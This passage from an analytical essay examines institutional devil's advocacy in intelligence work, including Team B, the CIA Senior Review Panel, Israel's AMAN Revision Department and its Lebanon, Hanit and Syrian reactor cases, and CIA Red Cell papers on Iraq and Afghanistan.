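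Pipes's team had good reason to question the analysts' assumptions about Soviet intentions. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* acknowledges that analysts constantly made judgements about those intentions, "sometimes explicitly but more often assumed", and a similar assumption about Arab intentions had failed in 1973. But the people who chose the team picked members with a reputation for taking a darker view of Moscow than the analysts did, which largely determined the result. The members were well placed to notice where the analysts had been too relaxed, but had little inclination to look for places where they had been too alarmed. Anyone who knew the membership could have predicted the disagreement, so readers learned little from the fact that the team disagreed. The analysts could also dismiss the whole report as politics, including any sound criticism.

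In March 1977 an official wrote in the CIA's *Improving Intelligence Analysis* that competing teams should contain "a mix of views". He did not mention Team B, but he warned that a team dominated by one set of biases might not examine significant hypotheses rigorously. In 2005 the presidential commission on US intelligence about Iraq's weapons criticized Team B openly. It wanted explicitly contrarian groups that would not simply take a harder line, as it believed Team B had done.

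The choice of members may not fully explain why some B Teams worked better than others. The same people chose all three teams, and the two that worked well had technical subjects, where measurements can narrow a disagreement. Three pairs of teams are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the members. Pipes continued to defend the exercise as necessary, but it had a poor reputation among intelligence officers. Richards Heuer, a CIA specialist in analytic methods, said the name made him think of "predictable failure and entrenched warfare between long-term adversaries".

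### The Senior Review Panel

CIA officials continued to consider cautious forms of devil's advocacy. The CIA memo of 1977 compared it with three other techniques: giving separate groups a hypothesis each, having two teams study the same problem independently, and asking analysts to list alternative conclusions beside their best judgement. All four would take staff, money and managers' time, so the official who wrote it wanted to reserve them for problems with serious policy implications. He told managers that they would also learn the arguments against their judgements in advance and be better prepared to defend them, though a manager who used a challenge only for that purpose would leave the assessment unchanged.

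Another CIA study that spring reported that an advocate had been "very useful" on one national estimate. Several interviewees wanted to confine the technique to subjects with substantial uncertainty and debate. That would have excluded the unanimous estimates for which Graham had proposed artificial dissents.

In the late 1970s the Director created a Senior Review Panel, originally three people with distinguished careers in government, the military and academia. Officials expected its members to act as devil's advocates on selected papers and to bring out conclusions that analysts had neglected, especially worst cases. In a March 1982 memo, published as the CIA's *Senior Review Panel* (1982), the Director made the panel a separate body that would report to him and his deputy through the chairman of the National Intelligence Council, to which the National Intelligence Officers now belonged.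 This gave its members some distance from the analysts, but he also wrote that they would have to work with the agencies' managers on a "cooperative, non-adversarial basis".

That year the council's chairman asked the panel about using devil's advocates more systematically in estimates. The members answered in November that the technique had a mixed record but could be valuable. They thought it might make analysts go through the evidence more thoroughly and make readers more aware of the range of probabilities. They expected problems with getting the agencies to take part and with the format and distribution of the papers.

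The panel recommended trying the idea as an experiment on one subject, or two at most. Participants would test the alternative view, work out its consequences and draw up early indicators of whether it was coming true. The indicators partly answer the managers' old complaint about role-playing, because readers can check an advocate's case against them. But the panel wanted the analysts who handled the daily material to run the experiment, and Shryock had thought such people were the least likely to escape their own assumptions.

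In its winter 1985 issue, the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, reprinted an Israeli officer's article on why AMAN had set up its devil's advocate office and how it worked. Graham had told Colby almost nine years earlier that the idea was worth further experiment.

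## The Israeli department's record up to 2006

As far as the public record goes, the Revision Department was right and the official assessment wrong on three important questions before the end of 2006: Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in 2000, Hamas's election victory in January 2006, and the anti-ship missile with which Hizballah, the Lebanese Shia movement, hit an Israeli warship that July. Most of the detail comes from the officers involved. Sternberg and his colleagues wrote their history's case studies with two former heads of the department and a deputy head, and they warn that these are one side's testimony.

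### Leaving Lebanon

In the late 1990s Israel held a strip of southern Lebanon that it called the security zone. In 1997 a helicopter crash killed 73 soldiers on their way to bases there, and a Hizballah ambush killed 12 naval commandos. Israel did not claim the land and meant to return it under a peace agreement, but Syria, which dominated Lebanon, would not allow a Lebanese agreement until Syria had its own. The army opposed leaving without an agreement.

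AMAN forecast that if Israel left Lebanon without Syria's consent, attacks from there would increase and target Israel itself, causing far more casualties than staying. On 27 March 1998 Colonel Shmuel Even, who headed the Revision Department, issued a formal contrary paper. He predicted that a unilateral withdrawal would significantly reduce attacks on Israel, "at least in the coming years". He had no secret reports to support this and argued from the interests of those involved. Hizballah and Syria had sought an Israeli withdrawal for years and would not risk losing it by provoking the army to return. The Shia population of the south, on whom Hizballah depended, wanted to rebuild. Syria expected Israel to retaliate on Syrian soil, and wanted Washington to stop regarding it as a sponsor of terrorism.

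On 13 May 1999, shortly before the election that made Ehud Barak prime minister, Even issued a second paper. It went further, predicting that Hizballah would not act against the northern border after a withdrawal. AMAN's leaders discussed Even's papers at several meetings and rejected them. They also argued that a withdrawal would be a triumph for Hizballah and would encourage Palestinians and Arab states to imitate it.

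Barak, however, told the chief of staff that he would leave Lebanon by July 2000 whether or not he reached an agreement with Syria. Sternberg and his colleagues, relying on reports from Barak's military secretary and intelligence aide, say that the prime minister's office listened to the department and that Barak found its papers useful in his discussions. The department's right to write to national leaders mattered because AMAN's director disagreed with the papers. But Barak had apparently already made up his mind. This is close to what the American managers had feared, that a leader with two opposed assessments would choose the one that suited him, although Barak chose the better one.

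The army left in late May 2000, and attacks along the border fell. Hizballah carried out most of its later attacks in a small disputed area near the Golan Heights, where it kidnapped soldiers that October. In *Intelligence in the War*, former AMAN director Ze'evi Farkash (2017) counts three failed kidnapping attempts before July 2006, when Hizballah seized two soldiers and killed eight others, setting off a war. Even's first forecast therefore held for about six years, while his second, if taken literally, failed within five months.

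The department's reasoning is harder to judge than its forecast. Colonel Shlomo Kashi, who became head in November 1999, also expected a quiet border, but for nearly the opposite reason. Even had described the withdrawal as a prize that Hizballah would protect. Kashi thought Hizballah wanted Israel to stay, because the occupation justified its weapons. When attacks increased in May 2000, AMAN's analysts thought Hizballah wanted to be seen driving Israel out in humiliation. Kashi wrote that Hizballah was trying to delay or prevent the withdrawal, and nobody replied. A quiet border fits both Even's and Kashi's explanations, so it cannot show which was right.

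Amos Gilboa, the retired brigadier general who listed the department's rights, has argued that AMAN's view of the withdrawal was more balanced than reported. Sternberg and his colleagues cite several supporting details from his 2016 book on the withdrawal. Early in 2000 the head of the Research Division's northern section had his own staff prepare a contrary paper, which the division's leaders discussed properly. On 4 May AMAN judged that Hizballah hoped to provoke a round of fighting that would make it difficult for Israel to leave. This was close to Kashi's view. The division also softened its forecast and allowed that Hizballah might not attack across the border.

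AMAN also had the excuse that the government had not invited its director, Amos Malka, to the cabinet's discussion of the withdrawal. Two officials responsible for Lebanon had proposed basing the withdrawal on a UN Security Council resolution, which made it a more coordinated step than the one AMAN had been assessing. AMAN's argument about imitation also remains open, because a Palestinian uprising began that autumn and quiet on the Lebanese border does not show whether the withdrawal encouraged it. Still, the contrary papers did not change the main assessment, and Gilboa's defence fits the range of opinion inside AMAN better than it fits the advice its leaders gave.

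Captain Liat Levi, who wrote the northern section's contrary paper, may have made the best forecast. When Malka asked what she really thought, she said there would be a little terrorism after a withdrawal, but not "quiet and tranquillity". This was more accurate than the case she had been told to make in the paper.

### Hamas wins an election

On 25 January 2006 Hamas won a majority in the Palestinian parliament. Officially, Israel had expected Fatah, the ruling party, to stay ahead, and the Revision Department is credited with arguing the opposite. This is the least documented of the three cases. Sternberg and his colleagues leave it out of their case studies, and their bibliography lists no paper by the department on the election, so their history does not show how firmly the department made its forecast, who read it or whether anyone acted on it.

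Those gaps matter more for an election than for most subjects. With two main parties, anyone told to contradict a forecast that Fatah will win has to say that Hamas will, so the department could have been right without any special understanding of Palestinian voters. By contrast, the reasons Even gave for expecting a quiet border are on record, and readers can check them against what happened.

### The missile that hit the *Hanit*

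In April 2003 Kashi gave a lecture to naval intelligence officers on starting from a hypothesis and then looking for evidence. They asked for an example and chose the question of whether Hizballah had weapons designed for use against Israel's navy. The accepted answer was that it had nothing better than artillery firing out to sea. Kashi asked whether Iran had anything suitable to supply, and the officers said it made coastal missiles. He asked whether Iran would refuse to supply them, which seemed unlikely because it had already given Hizballah rockets with a range of 250 kilometres. The officers laughed when he asked whether Hizballah would turn the missiles down.

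Kashi told them that either Israel had failed to collect the evidence or its analysts had failed to understand what they had. He then searched the files himself and found several reports that Hizballah had coastal missiles. Some of the reports pointed to the C-802, a long-range anti-ship missile. The next day he wrote to the navy's intelligence research department, with copies to the research offices at AMAN, that the department's analysts had not absorbed this information and that naval units did not know of it. He got no answer. He did not write to naval intelligence again, though he checked for new reports every month until July 2006 and found none.

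On the morning of 14 July 2006, two days into the war, the head of naval intelligence asked his staff whether Hizballah could threaten the navy's ships. Most said no. One lieutenant colonel thought Hizballah had coastal missiles, but his only basis was a gut feeling. He wrote to colleagues at midday, including Kashi, apparently without changing the navy's view. That evening Hizballah fired at Israeli ships off Beirut. One missile hit the *Hanit*, one of the navy's most advanced ships, and killed four of its crew. People long disputed the type of missile. Carlson, in *Attack on INS Hanit*, concludes from photographs of the damage and a crew member's recollection that it was a C-802, or the Iranian version of it, and that it exploded after striking a loading crane.

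Globes reported within days that the navy's first investigation blamed only a lack of intelligence about the missile. Kashi had the letter that proved this wrong. He told AMAN's director about it the morning after the attack, and a search found that naval intelligence had drafted a reply in July 2003 but never sent it. In the draft, naval intelligence accepted that the reports existed but argued, among other things, that Iran had no reason to give such a sophisticated missile to a non-state terrorist organisation.

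Like the analysts of October 1973, the officers who drafted the reply dismissed evidence because it did not fit their idea of what a sensible adversary would do. Kashi also began by asking what Iran would sensibly do, but he used the answer to decide what to search for. Most of his reports came from one type of source and nothing from another source confirmed them. That weakness was a good reason to look for confirmation, and the navy had three years to do so.

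Nobody asked Kashi to testify to the inquiries. In mid-October 2006 he learned by chance that the chief of staff was about to review the attack, and asked to attend. After he described the letter, the chief of staff had the intelligence inquiry redone. StrategyPage (2006), a military news site, reported later that month that military intelligence had told naval intelligence about the missiles three years earlier. The timing suggests that this report drew on the same review and is not independent confirmation. In November a committee under Brigadier General Nir Maor found that the forces had not properly understood or absorbed the operational situation (Kessner, 2006, *Committee*).

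The department's warning was correct but did not save anyone. Sternberg and his colleagues wonder whether sending the letter was enough or whether the department should also have checked what happened to it.

### Where the department was wrong

The clearest documented miss is the nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building near Deir ez-Zor. In January 2006 a major in AMAN's Research Division, whom Sternberg and his colleagues call Y., circulated a paper suggesting that the Syrians might be building one. He had earlier been wrong about Iraq, which he thought had an active nuclear programme, and Libya, which he thought did not. For Syria, he recommended searching for suspicious buildings near the Euphrates, and by July AMAN's imagery analysts had picked out the right one. Many of his colleagues thought he had lost his mind. Weeks before conclusive proof arrived, an outside expert accused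 him in front of his officers of hallucinating and misleading the country.

The Revision Department did not defend him. In reply to a paper by the Research Division, it wrote that Syria had committed itself to secret research with possible nuclear uses but was still at an early stage. It based this judgement on how few people were involved and who they were. Sternberg and his colleagues call this a failure of imagination. They date the reply to November 2006 in their text and to November 2007 in a footnote. The earlier date makes more sense, since Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007.

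Y. did owe something to the department, however. He called his paper "Out of the Box" and presented it as material for brainstorming. He later explained that this made it a kind of *ipcha mistabra* and reduced the risk of looking foolish or irresponsible. He believed what he was writing, but he used the form of assigned dissent as cover. A count of the department's correct forecasts would not include this benefit.

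Later cases are harder to judge. In August 2010 AMAN's director asked the department for a contrary paper on Egypt, where the Research Division expected power to pass smoothly from President Mubarak to a successor within the regime. The department wrote that the security services were barely containing public anger, which it expected to break out around the time of Mubarak's death. In January 2011 its officers presented the paper to the division's analysts, who asked what the officers themselves expected. They answered that an orderly succession was likely, but that the risk of upheaval from mass protest was greater than the division believed. The revolution began about a week later. The paper was closer to the truth than its writers' own opinion, but neither predicted that protests would bring Mubarak down while he was alive. Like the division, the department had failed to draw attention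 to the trends weakening governments across the region.

The division had not answered the paper, although since 2008 AMAN's rules had required it to respond in writing to every formal contrary paper and hold a discussion chaired by the director or the head of research. The department did better on Syria. From March 2011 it consistently said that President Assad would survive the uprising, while in June the division thought that he probably would not. Assad stayed in power until December 2024, partly because of Russian and Iranian intervention. Sternberg and his colleagues admit that the department's reasoning was not necessarily correct, even though its conclusion was.

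### Few successes, and perhaps secret ones

In 2008 the department's head said that there were few examples of success, which is credible because he had every reason to say the opposite. But nobody has published the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. Sternberg and his colleagues say that the department produces many dozens of papers a year, of which only a handful are formal contrary papers. Even two or three of those a year since 1974 would add up to between 60 and 100 by 2006. The three known successes could then be a small fraction of the total, though at least one of them, Kashi's warning about the missile, was a letter rather than a formal contrary paper.

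Some successes may be secret. If analysts changed an assessment in time, the public would probably not hear about it, particularly if the change prevented the event. But secrecy also hides failures, and retired officers have less reason to write about false alarms. Brigadier General Yossi Baidatz, a former head of research, has called the Lebanon papers the department's greatest success, which suggests that there is no much larger secret one, at least none that he knows of and can mention. The possibility of secret successes means three may not be the true total, but it is not evidence in the department's favor.

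### When acting on a challenge pays

Sternberg and his colleagues say that the department needs to be right only a few times to be worth its negligible cost. A stronger version of the claim is that one correct warning justifies the unit. If the only cost is the pay of two officers and their staff, this is easy to accept, given what the war of 1973 cost Israel. But a warning prevents nothing until somebody acts on it, and acting also costs something. Acting on a challenge pays when

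p × s × L > C

where p is the chance that the challenge is right, s is the share of the loss that acting would prevent, L is the loss, and C is the cost of acting. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3 of a unit's 50 challenges are right and that acting in time prevents half the loss. Then p is 0.06 and s is 0.5, so L must be more than about 33 times C. A government that acted on all 50 challenges would pay C 50 times and save half of three losses.

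The *Hanit* warning would probably have passed this test. In 2003 the navy could have asked for more intelligence on the missiles, which would have taken very little effort. In July 2006 it could have told its crews to treat the threat as real. That evening a different Israeli ship's electronic defences diverted another Hizballah missile, which went on to sink a merchant vessel. Defences could evidently work, so s was well above zero. The loss could also have been much greater. Sternberg and his colleagues think a hit on the hull might have killed several times as many sailors and even sunk the ship. According to a paper for the Israeli military by Eli Sharvit, Dovi Raz and Merav Tzur, the navy changed its deployment after the attack and had limited influence on the war apart from the blockade.

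Acting on a warning of a surprise attack may mean calling up the reserves, which disrupts the whole country. Few challenges would justify that on a 6 per cent chance of being right. Acting on the Lebanon papers was an even bigger step, because Israel had to give up the security zone, and if AMAN was right the harm would include civilian deaths in the north. A leader would need much more than a 6 per cent chance that the department was right.

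One correct warning is enough to justify the department only if officials act on it and do not waste more on false warnings than they gain from the correct one. By this measure, the public record up to 2006 offers little support for the department. Nobody acted on the missile warning, the effect of the Hamas forecast is unknown, and Barak had already decided to leave Lebanon. The department is easier to justify if officials start with the response that takes the least work, such as searching the files again; Kashi's search took about a day.

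### What an objection tells the reader

The 6 per cent in the example is an average over everything the unit writes. An objection should raise a reader's doubt about an assessment if the unit is selective, but not if it always objects. To illustrate with more invented figures, suppose a reader thinks an assessment has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and the unit objects to 40 per cent of wrong assessments and 10 per cent of right ones. Of 10,000 such assessments, 200 would be wrong and 9,800 right, so the unit would object to 80 wrong ones and 980 right ones. Since 80 of the 1,060 objections would be justified, an objection would raise the reader's doubt from 2 per cent to about 7.5 per cent.

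The last column of the table applies the formula to these chances, with s still at 0.5 and on the assumption that the challenge is right whenever the assessment is wrong.

| Illustrative case | Chance that the assessment is wrong | Loss that would justify acting |
|---|---|---|
| The unit always objects | 2% | more than 100 C |
| A selective unit objects | about 7.5% | more than about 27 C |
| A selective unit says nothing | about 1.3% | more than about 150 C |

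A reader who finds the unit's argument convincing can go well above 7.5 per cent, but a busy official often knows little more than that the unit objected.

The last row shows a risk of objecting selectively. When such a unit does not object, readers should become slightly more confident, but they may easily become much more confident. The department's paper on the Syrian reactor went further than silence by giving the sceptics a second opinion that played down the danger.

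In practice the department was selective about writing formal contrary papers, and their rarity gave them weight. But its head did not choose every subject, as the Egyptian paper shows, and readers can learn little about the department's own doubts from a paper the director ordered. Although Even believed the case he made, his papers would have looked the same if he had not.

Repeating a warning also weakens it. The department returned to the subject of withdrawal from Lebanon at least six times between March 1998 and May 2000, and the book's bibliography lists an October 1984 paper entitled "Unilateral Withdrawal from Lebanon – Why Not?" Unless something had changed in between, readers learned little from a second paper that they had not learned from the first. Sternberg and his colleagues also remark that people get used to warnings. Kashi's opponents in AMAN often pointed out that his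 case rested on conjecture, and he had no new reports to answer them with.

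## The CIA Red Cell since September 2001

George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, created the CIA Red Cell overnight in September 2001. US officials had spent over a year in 1974–75 debating whether to appoint a permanent challenger, but did not appoint one. Micah Zenko, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wrote a book on red teams, describes the unit's creation in a *Foreign Policy* article reproduced on the blog Isegoria. Around midnight on 12 September, Tenet called his chief of staff and Jami Miscik, a senior manager of the CIA's analysts, to his office. White House officials were sure that there were more plots against the United States and wanted the CIA to anticipate a wider range of them. Tenet's instruction was "Tell me things others don't and make [senior officials] feel uncomfortable."

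Miscik and two senior analysts set up the Red Cell the next morning. This probably explains why accounts of the founding differ by a day. Some CIA officers date it to 12 September, when Tenet gave the order, while The CyberWire's *The Red Cell* and other press accounts give 13 September, when his staff carried it out.

Accounts also differ on whom Tenet wanted to upset. Zenko's article puts "senior officials" in square brackets, so the words are his gloss. Paul Frandano, who co-directed the unit for its first four years, remembered an order to "piss off senior analysts". Mark Henshaw, a later member, told students in an interview, WORLD's *Red Cell insider*, that Tenet wanted to make the other analysts nervous. A unit can unsettle analysts by disputing their assessments, but to unsettle senior officials it may have to tell them that their policy rests on a mistake. A director who serves the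 president has less reason to welcome that.

The CIA's analysts had done little of this kind of work before the attacks. In 2005 the agency's inspector general found only one piece of alternative analysis by the Counterterrorist Center group that assessed terrorism. The group's analysts remembered producing none and said they "did not have the luxury to do so".

The 9/11 Commission listed a failure of imagination among its findings. *Reflections on Readings on 9/11, Iraq WMD, and Detention and Interrogation Program* (Petersen, 2017) contrasts this with the view of the judge Richard Posner, who thought the charge unfair because the plot was so grotesque and unprecedented. Henshaw similarly argues that an analyst who predicted the attacks the day before would probably have been laughed out of the room. If so, a Red Cell founded a year earlier might have described the plot and changed nothing.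 The actual unit began when officials were unusually willing to believe strange warnings.

Miscik wanted creative people who could take the existing reports and put them together differently. By design, none of the first members was an expert on terrorism, and only one specialised in the Middle East. The group had junior and senior CIA analysts, a mid-level federal employee, an analyst from the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and a CIA case officer. Shryock had suggested similar people in 1974. Carmen Medina, a senior CIA analyst, nevertheless thought the early unit was "way too masculine and way too white" and lacked perspectives from the developing world. Members without expertise on al-Qaeda could avoid the specialists' assumptions about it but might still share those of most Americans.

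### Provoking thought without giving an assessment

Each Red Cell paper released from 2003 has a short statement of the unit's job in the margin. The unit was to think unconventionally about "the full range of relevant analytic issues", and its papers were "intended to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment".

Because of that disclaimer, the unit's members do not have to get specialists to agree to a text. Henshaw describes an expert with 20 years' experience who learns that the Red Cell has shown a policymaker a possibility the expert ruled out long ago, in a paper nobody cleared with him. Members can also write about an event without saying how likely it is, or from very little evidence. The disclaimer protects the analysts as well, because the CIA's official assessment stays the same.

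The drawback of Red Cell papers is that the reader does not know what to do next. Philip Mudd, who was deputy director for analysis at the Counterterrorist Center, did not object to the papers, but says he always asked, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" A National Intelligence Officer had made nearly the same complaint about devil's advocates in the 1970s. Robert Gates, a former Director of Central Intelligence, thought that policymakers depend on authoritative analysis but are also drawn to unorthodox views, because they know the world is not simple and mistrust anyone who offers only one outcome.

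The disclaimer also makes the papers hard to judge as right or wrong. Events could disprove the prediction by the head of Israel's Revision Department that attacks would fall after a withdrawal from Lebanon, but nothing a dictator does can disprove a Red Cell writer's claim that he might send a double into exile. In the Israeli officers' terms, most of the released American papers are alternative thinking and few are *ipcha mistabra*.

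### How the unit worked

The unit's 2003 papers were headed "DCI Red Cell". According to a note in the margin, the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) had commissioned the head of the CIA's analytic directorate to create the unit. In 2005 the new post of Director of National Intelligence replaced the DCI as head of US intelligence. By 2010 the heading was "CIA Red Cell", and according to the note, the "Director of Intelligence", who headed the CIA's analytic directorate, had given the unit its task. An undated seminar notice, the Belfer Center's *CIA Red Cell*, also places the unit in that directorate and calls it small and senior.

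The two units' formal reporting lines moved in opposite directions. In 1983 AMAN moved its department from the head of research to the director. The Red Cell's papers at first carried the Director's name, but later, as far as the papers show, the unit answered to the head of the analysts it was supposed to provoke. The Red Cell's change may have made less difference in practice, since the analytic directorate had supplied most of its staff from the beginning.

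In *Red Team*, the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript of his book launch, Zenko puts the first staff at six or seven people. About a year after the attacks, TIME's *Failures of Intelligence* reported "a dozen free thinkers", so the unit may have grown. Henshaw stayed three years. Limited postings bring in new people before the old ones settle into a house style, but members soon need their next job from managers they may have annoyed.

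According to Henshaw, the members wrote only about terrorism for about a year, until Tenet told them to cover everything the agency did. The early papers were three-page memos with titles such as "How Usama Might Try to Sink the US Economy". In another, about the view from bin Laden's cave, the writers had him reflect in the first person on the attacks and what he would do next.

The Red Cell worked fast. Its Report Number 102 is dated 7 February 2003, and Number 107 is dated 13 March. If the unit numbered its reports in sequence from the start, it wrote about six a month for 18 months. Its total output was higher, because "special memoranda" had no numbers and at least three of them appeared in those same few weeks. One Israeli review, by contrast, took an officer about a month. Six or a dozen people who write this often will usually offer readers ideas to consider and will seldom have time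 to re-examine a large body of reports.

CIA officials stamped the Red Cell's papers differently from ordinary analysis so that nobody could confuse the two. They also tried to time the papers to the president's schedule and coming diplomatic meetings because, according to Zenko, a controversial paper goes unread if its subject doesn't worry the White House that week. But this timing favours subjects that officials are already focused on. For example, no meeting on the president's schedule would have prompted a paper on India's nuclear test in 1974.

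### The Israeli rights, applied to the Red Cell

Gilboa's six rights are a convenient test of the Red Cell's independence, although the CIA has published no comparable list.

| Right of the Revision Department | What is known about the Red Cell |
|---|---|
| Choose its own subjects | Partly. Somebody outside the unit requested at least two of the released papers |
| Publish without a veto | Specialists did not have to clear papers. Whether the unit's superiors could hold one back is not public |
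| Read raw reports | Probably. Miscik wanted members to rework existing reporting, and one paper mentions a single intelligence report |
| Attend meetings | Not public |
| Write to national leaders | In practice yes, since officials timed papers for the White House |
| Freedom from liability | No public rule. The disclaimer on each paper gives its writers some cover |

The most important difference is the right to choose subjects. Someone outside the unit who requests a paper is more likely to read it, but people ask about the gaps they know they have. A policymaker who is certain that Iraq has chemical weapons will ask what Saddam Hussein might do with them, rather than whether he has them.

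AMAN's rules also gave its department more protection than the Red Cell had when relations with the analysts went badly. Henshaw thinks a unit like the Red Cell quickly becomes unpopular and survives only while a senior leader protects it, because otherwise the rest of the organisation will try to "neuter it or squash it". He says this has happened in the CIA but does not say when or how. However, the Red Cell's founders brought in people from outside the field they were to question, which AMAN had not done.

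### Saddam's last moves

The CIA has released several Red Cell papers from the six weeks before the US-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. They are the best available evidence of what the unit did when a wrong assessment had serious consequences. US intelligence agencies believed that Saddam had chemical and biological weapons and was hiding them from United Nations inspectors. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles.

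Two of these papers deal with the possibility that Saddam would go into exile, but the line analysts had addressed the subject first. The CIA's *If Saddam Escapes His Box*, a memo of 14 February 2003, has the Red Cell's heading, but according to its introduction, the CIA's Iraq analysts were the ones asked how Saddam might avoid war. They dismissed stepping down or faking his death as "non-starters", and thought he would gain little by exile because the allies wanted disarmament, which could proceed with or without him. They expected him to make slow, grudging concessions. If he acted more boldly, they thought his best chance was to accept the French and German plan for stronger inspections, which might delay an invasion until the summer heat.

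The Red Cell's *Anticipating Saddam's Last-Gasp* (CIA, 10 March 2003) considered the tactics that the analysts had ruled out. The unit had been asked to speculate on how Saddam might stall once the Security Council finished its deliberations. President Bush had recently said that exile would be acceptable if the next regime disarmed, and the Red Cell thought Saddam might exploit that. He could accept a Saudi offer of exile, ask for "brief" negotiations about his family's safety, and drag them out with a visiting foreign minister. He could resign in favour of someone he controlled. He could stage a coup against himself, perhaps "executing" one of his doubles, and return once the weather no longer suited an invasion. The paper also listed arresting the terrorist Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, staging a crisis with North Korea, and launching a pre-emptive attack with weapons of mass destruction.

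This looks like a useful disagreement with the Iraq analysts. But the writers do not mention the analysts' reasons for dismissing resignation or a faked death, or explain why those reasons were wrong, so a reader who had both papers would have two lists without any argument between them.

The CIA's *If Saddam Should Accept Exile* followed on 18 March 2003, the day after Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq. It considered how he might manipulate the offer and what would happen if he left, and argued that his acceptance would create nearly as many difficulties as his refusal. France or Russia could use even a few hours of uncertainty to propose a resolution suspending military action, and the man on the plane might be a double. If Saddam did leave, some governments would excuse the new regime from disarming, Kurdish and Shia rebels might seize territory, and a Sunni general might become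 "a new Saddam". The paper therefore advised that any offer should be non-negotiable, with a plane waiting, and that an international force including US and British troops should quickly occupy key points.

The paper draws its evidence from Saddam's known habits, the positions of other governments, and a comparison with the aftermath of the 1991 war. Much of the reasoning is sensible, and the practical advice would have been useful to an official with two days to prepare for an unlikely event. But it is hard to tell whom the paper was contradicting. Exile was the last way to avoid the war, and the paper gave reasons to distrust it and to send troops anyway. It did not make the opposing case, that a real departure might achieve most of what Washington wanted without an invasion.

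The treatment of Iraqi cooperation in the CIA memo of 10 March is more troubling. Iraq had begun destroying missiles, which the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, had reported as a significant step. The memo said Saddam could claim credit for this while keeping "selected weapons of choice". It treated any offer of full compliance by an early date as a plan to evade it, and any handover of newly found stocks or permission for scientists to be interviewed abroad as a delaying tactic. A government hiding weapons might do all this, but so might one that had none and was trying to prove it. The memo did not allow for the second possibility, so readers learned to treat any sign of disarmament as a further sign of deception. Analysts had reasoned in the same way about Egyptian troop movements in 1973.

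None of the released papers from these weeks questions whether the weapons existed. More depended on that assessment than on any other, so a standing contrarian unit had good reason to challenge it. The CIA has released only a handful of more than a hundred papers, and a more sceptical one may still be secret. But if the unit did write one, its members still expressed no doubt in the released papers that followed.

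### What the Iraq papers got right

It would be unfair to judge the Red Cell only by the assumption it shared with everyone else. Its Report Number 102 (2003) responded to a request to consider what would happen if Saddam Hussein went missing. Most observers expected him to die in his bunker or at the hands of a mob. The Red Cell thought he might have prepared hiding places and might rely on family and tribal ties in the Sunni centre of the country, and that US troops would depend on local help to catch him. It also expected jihadist recruits to arrive and Iraqis to hesitate to trust a new order while he was free. Saddam hid in that region until American soldiers found him in December 2003, and an insurgency grew.

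However, the paper's central scenario was a "WMD terror war", with powdered anthrax in government buildings and hidden Scud missiles. Readers could praise the paper for the hiding places or ridicule it for the anthrax. The writers attached no probabilities to either, so their record cannot settle which judgment is fair.

In the CIA's *Iraq* (2003), dated 15 February, the Red Cell considered how US commanders should handle an Iraqi surrender, arguing almost entirely from history. Grant let Confederate officers keep their horses for the spring ploughing. In 1945 the Allies made surviving German and Japanese leaders sign the surrender, something Germany's old rulers had avoided in 1918. The unit concluded that Iraqi soldiers should keep some dignity, because humiliated men take revenge and a new government might want to recruit the soldiers. It suggested applying the harshest terms to named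 organisations, such as the Iraqi Intelligence Service and the Special Republican Guard.

In May 2003 the US occupation authority dissolved the entire Iraqi army. Many people later considered this a serious mistake, and the Red Cell's paper contains much of the argument against it. It is not publicly known who read the paper. The unit could only present a good argument to officials, and no rule required them to reply.

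### The two papers that leaked

In 2010, WikiLeaks published two recent Red Cell papers that the CIA had not chosen to release. The statement in the margin had changed by then. It described the unit's role as being to "provoke thought and offer an alternative viewpoint" and no longer included the words disclaiming authority, though they remained on the agency's website.

*Afghanistan* (2010), a CIA Red Cell memo of 11 March, concerns western European support for the NATO force in Afghanistan. The Dutch government had just fallen over its troop commitment, and the Red Cell asked whether France and Germany might follow. The subtitle, "Why Counting on Apathy Might Not Be Enough", gives the main idea. In US government polls from autumn 2009, 80 per cent of French and German respondents opposed sending more troops, but at most 1.3 per cent named Afghanistan as their country's most urgent issue.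 French and German leaders could therefore ignore their voters. The Red Cell feared that a summer of heavy casualties would turn this passive opposition into demands for withdrawal.

The Red Cell then suggested messages to prevent it. French voters cared about civilians and refugees, so messages to them should describe what the Taliban would do to girls' schools, and could draw on French "guilt" about abandoning Afghans. Germans should hear that defeat might bring terrorism, opium and refugees. Afghan women would make good messengers because polls showed that women were less likely than men to support the war, by 22 percentage points in Germany and eight in France. The Red Cell also thought that President Obama could appeal directly to both publics. When pollsters reminded people that Obama had asked for more troops, support for sending them rose from 4 to 15 per cent in France and from 7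 to 13 per cent in Germany. The Red Cell acknowledged that these totals were small.

This paper has the best evidence of those discussed here because it uses polling, so a reader can check the figures and see how the recommendations follow from them. As for the forecast, France did bring its withdrawal forward after an Afghan soldier killed four French soldiers in January 2012, while German troops stayed until 2021. But the paper is contrarian only about political tactics. The Red Cell could challenge anything, yet here it produced a plan for selling an existing policy. The paper reports that many Germans thought the war a waste of resources, then goes straight on to how to change their minds without considering whether they might be right.

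The CIA's *What If Foreigners See the United States as an “Exporter of Terrorism”?* (5 February 2010) is closer to what Tenet had asked for. The memo applies a familiar American complaint about other countries to the United States. Its examples include David Headley, a Pakistani-American who did surveillance for the 2008 Mumbai attack, which killed more than 160 people, and Baruch Goldstein, a New York doctor who killed 29 Palestinians at prayer in Hebron in 1994. It also notes that Irish-Americans provided most of the financial support sent to the Irish Republican Army in the twentieth century. The memo concludes that Americans were wrong to believe that an open, multicultural society made radicalism less attractive to its citizens.

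The Red Cell paper "What If Foreigners See the United States as an 'Exporter of Terrorism'?" considered how other governments might act on that view. Since 2001 Washington had pressed them to hand over terrorism suspects, sometimes outside the courts. Those governments could demand American citizens in the same way and refuse further help if Washington declined. In an extreme case, one of them might secretly seize a suspect on American soil. The paper cited the arrest warrants Italy issued in 2005 for US agents who had abducted an Egyptian cleric there.

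The paper gives weak evidence that foreigners were coming to see the United States in this way. A few cases spread over 130 years show that Americans have taken part in terrorism abroad, but the paper does not compare the number with other countries' or cite any foreign official who used the phrase. It needed the premise only for a "what if" exercise, though, and its argument about reciprocity would hold even if the perception never spread. That argument may be the most useful in the released papers because it shows officials a drawback of their own policy that they had reason to overlook.

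### Think tank musings

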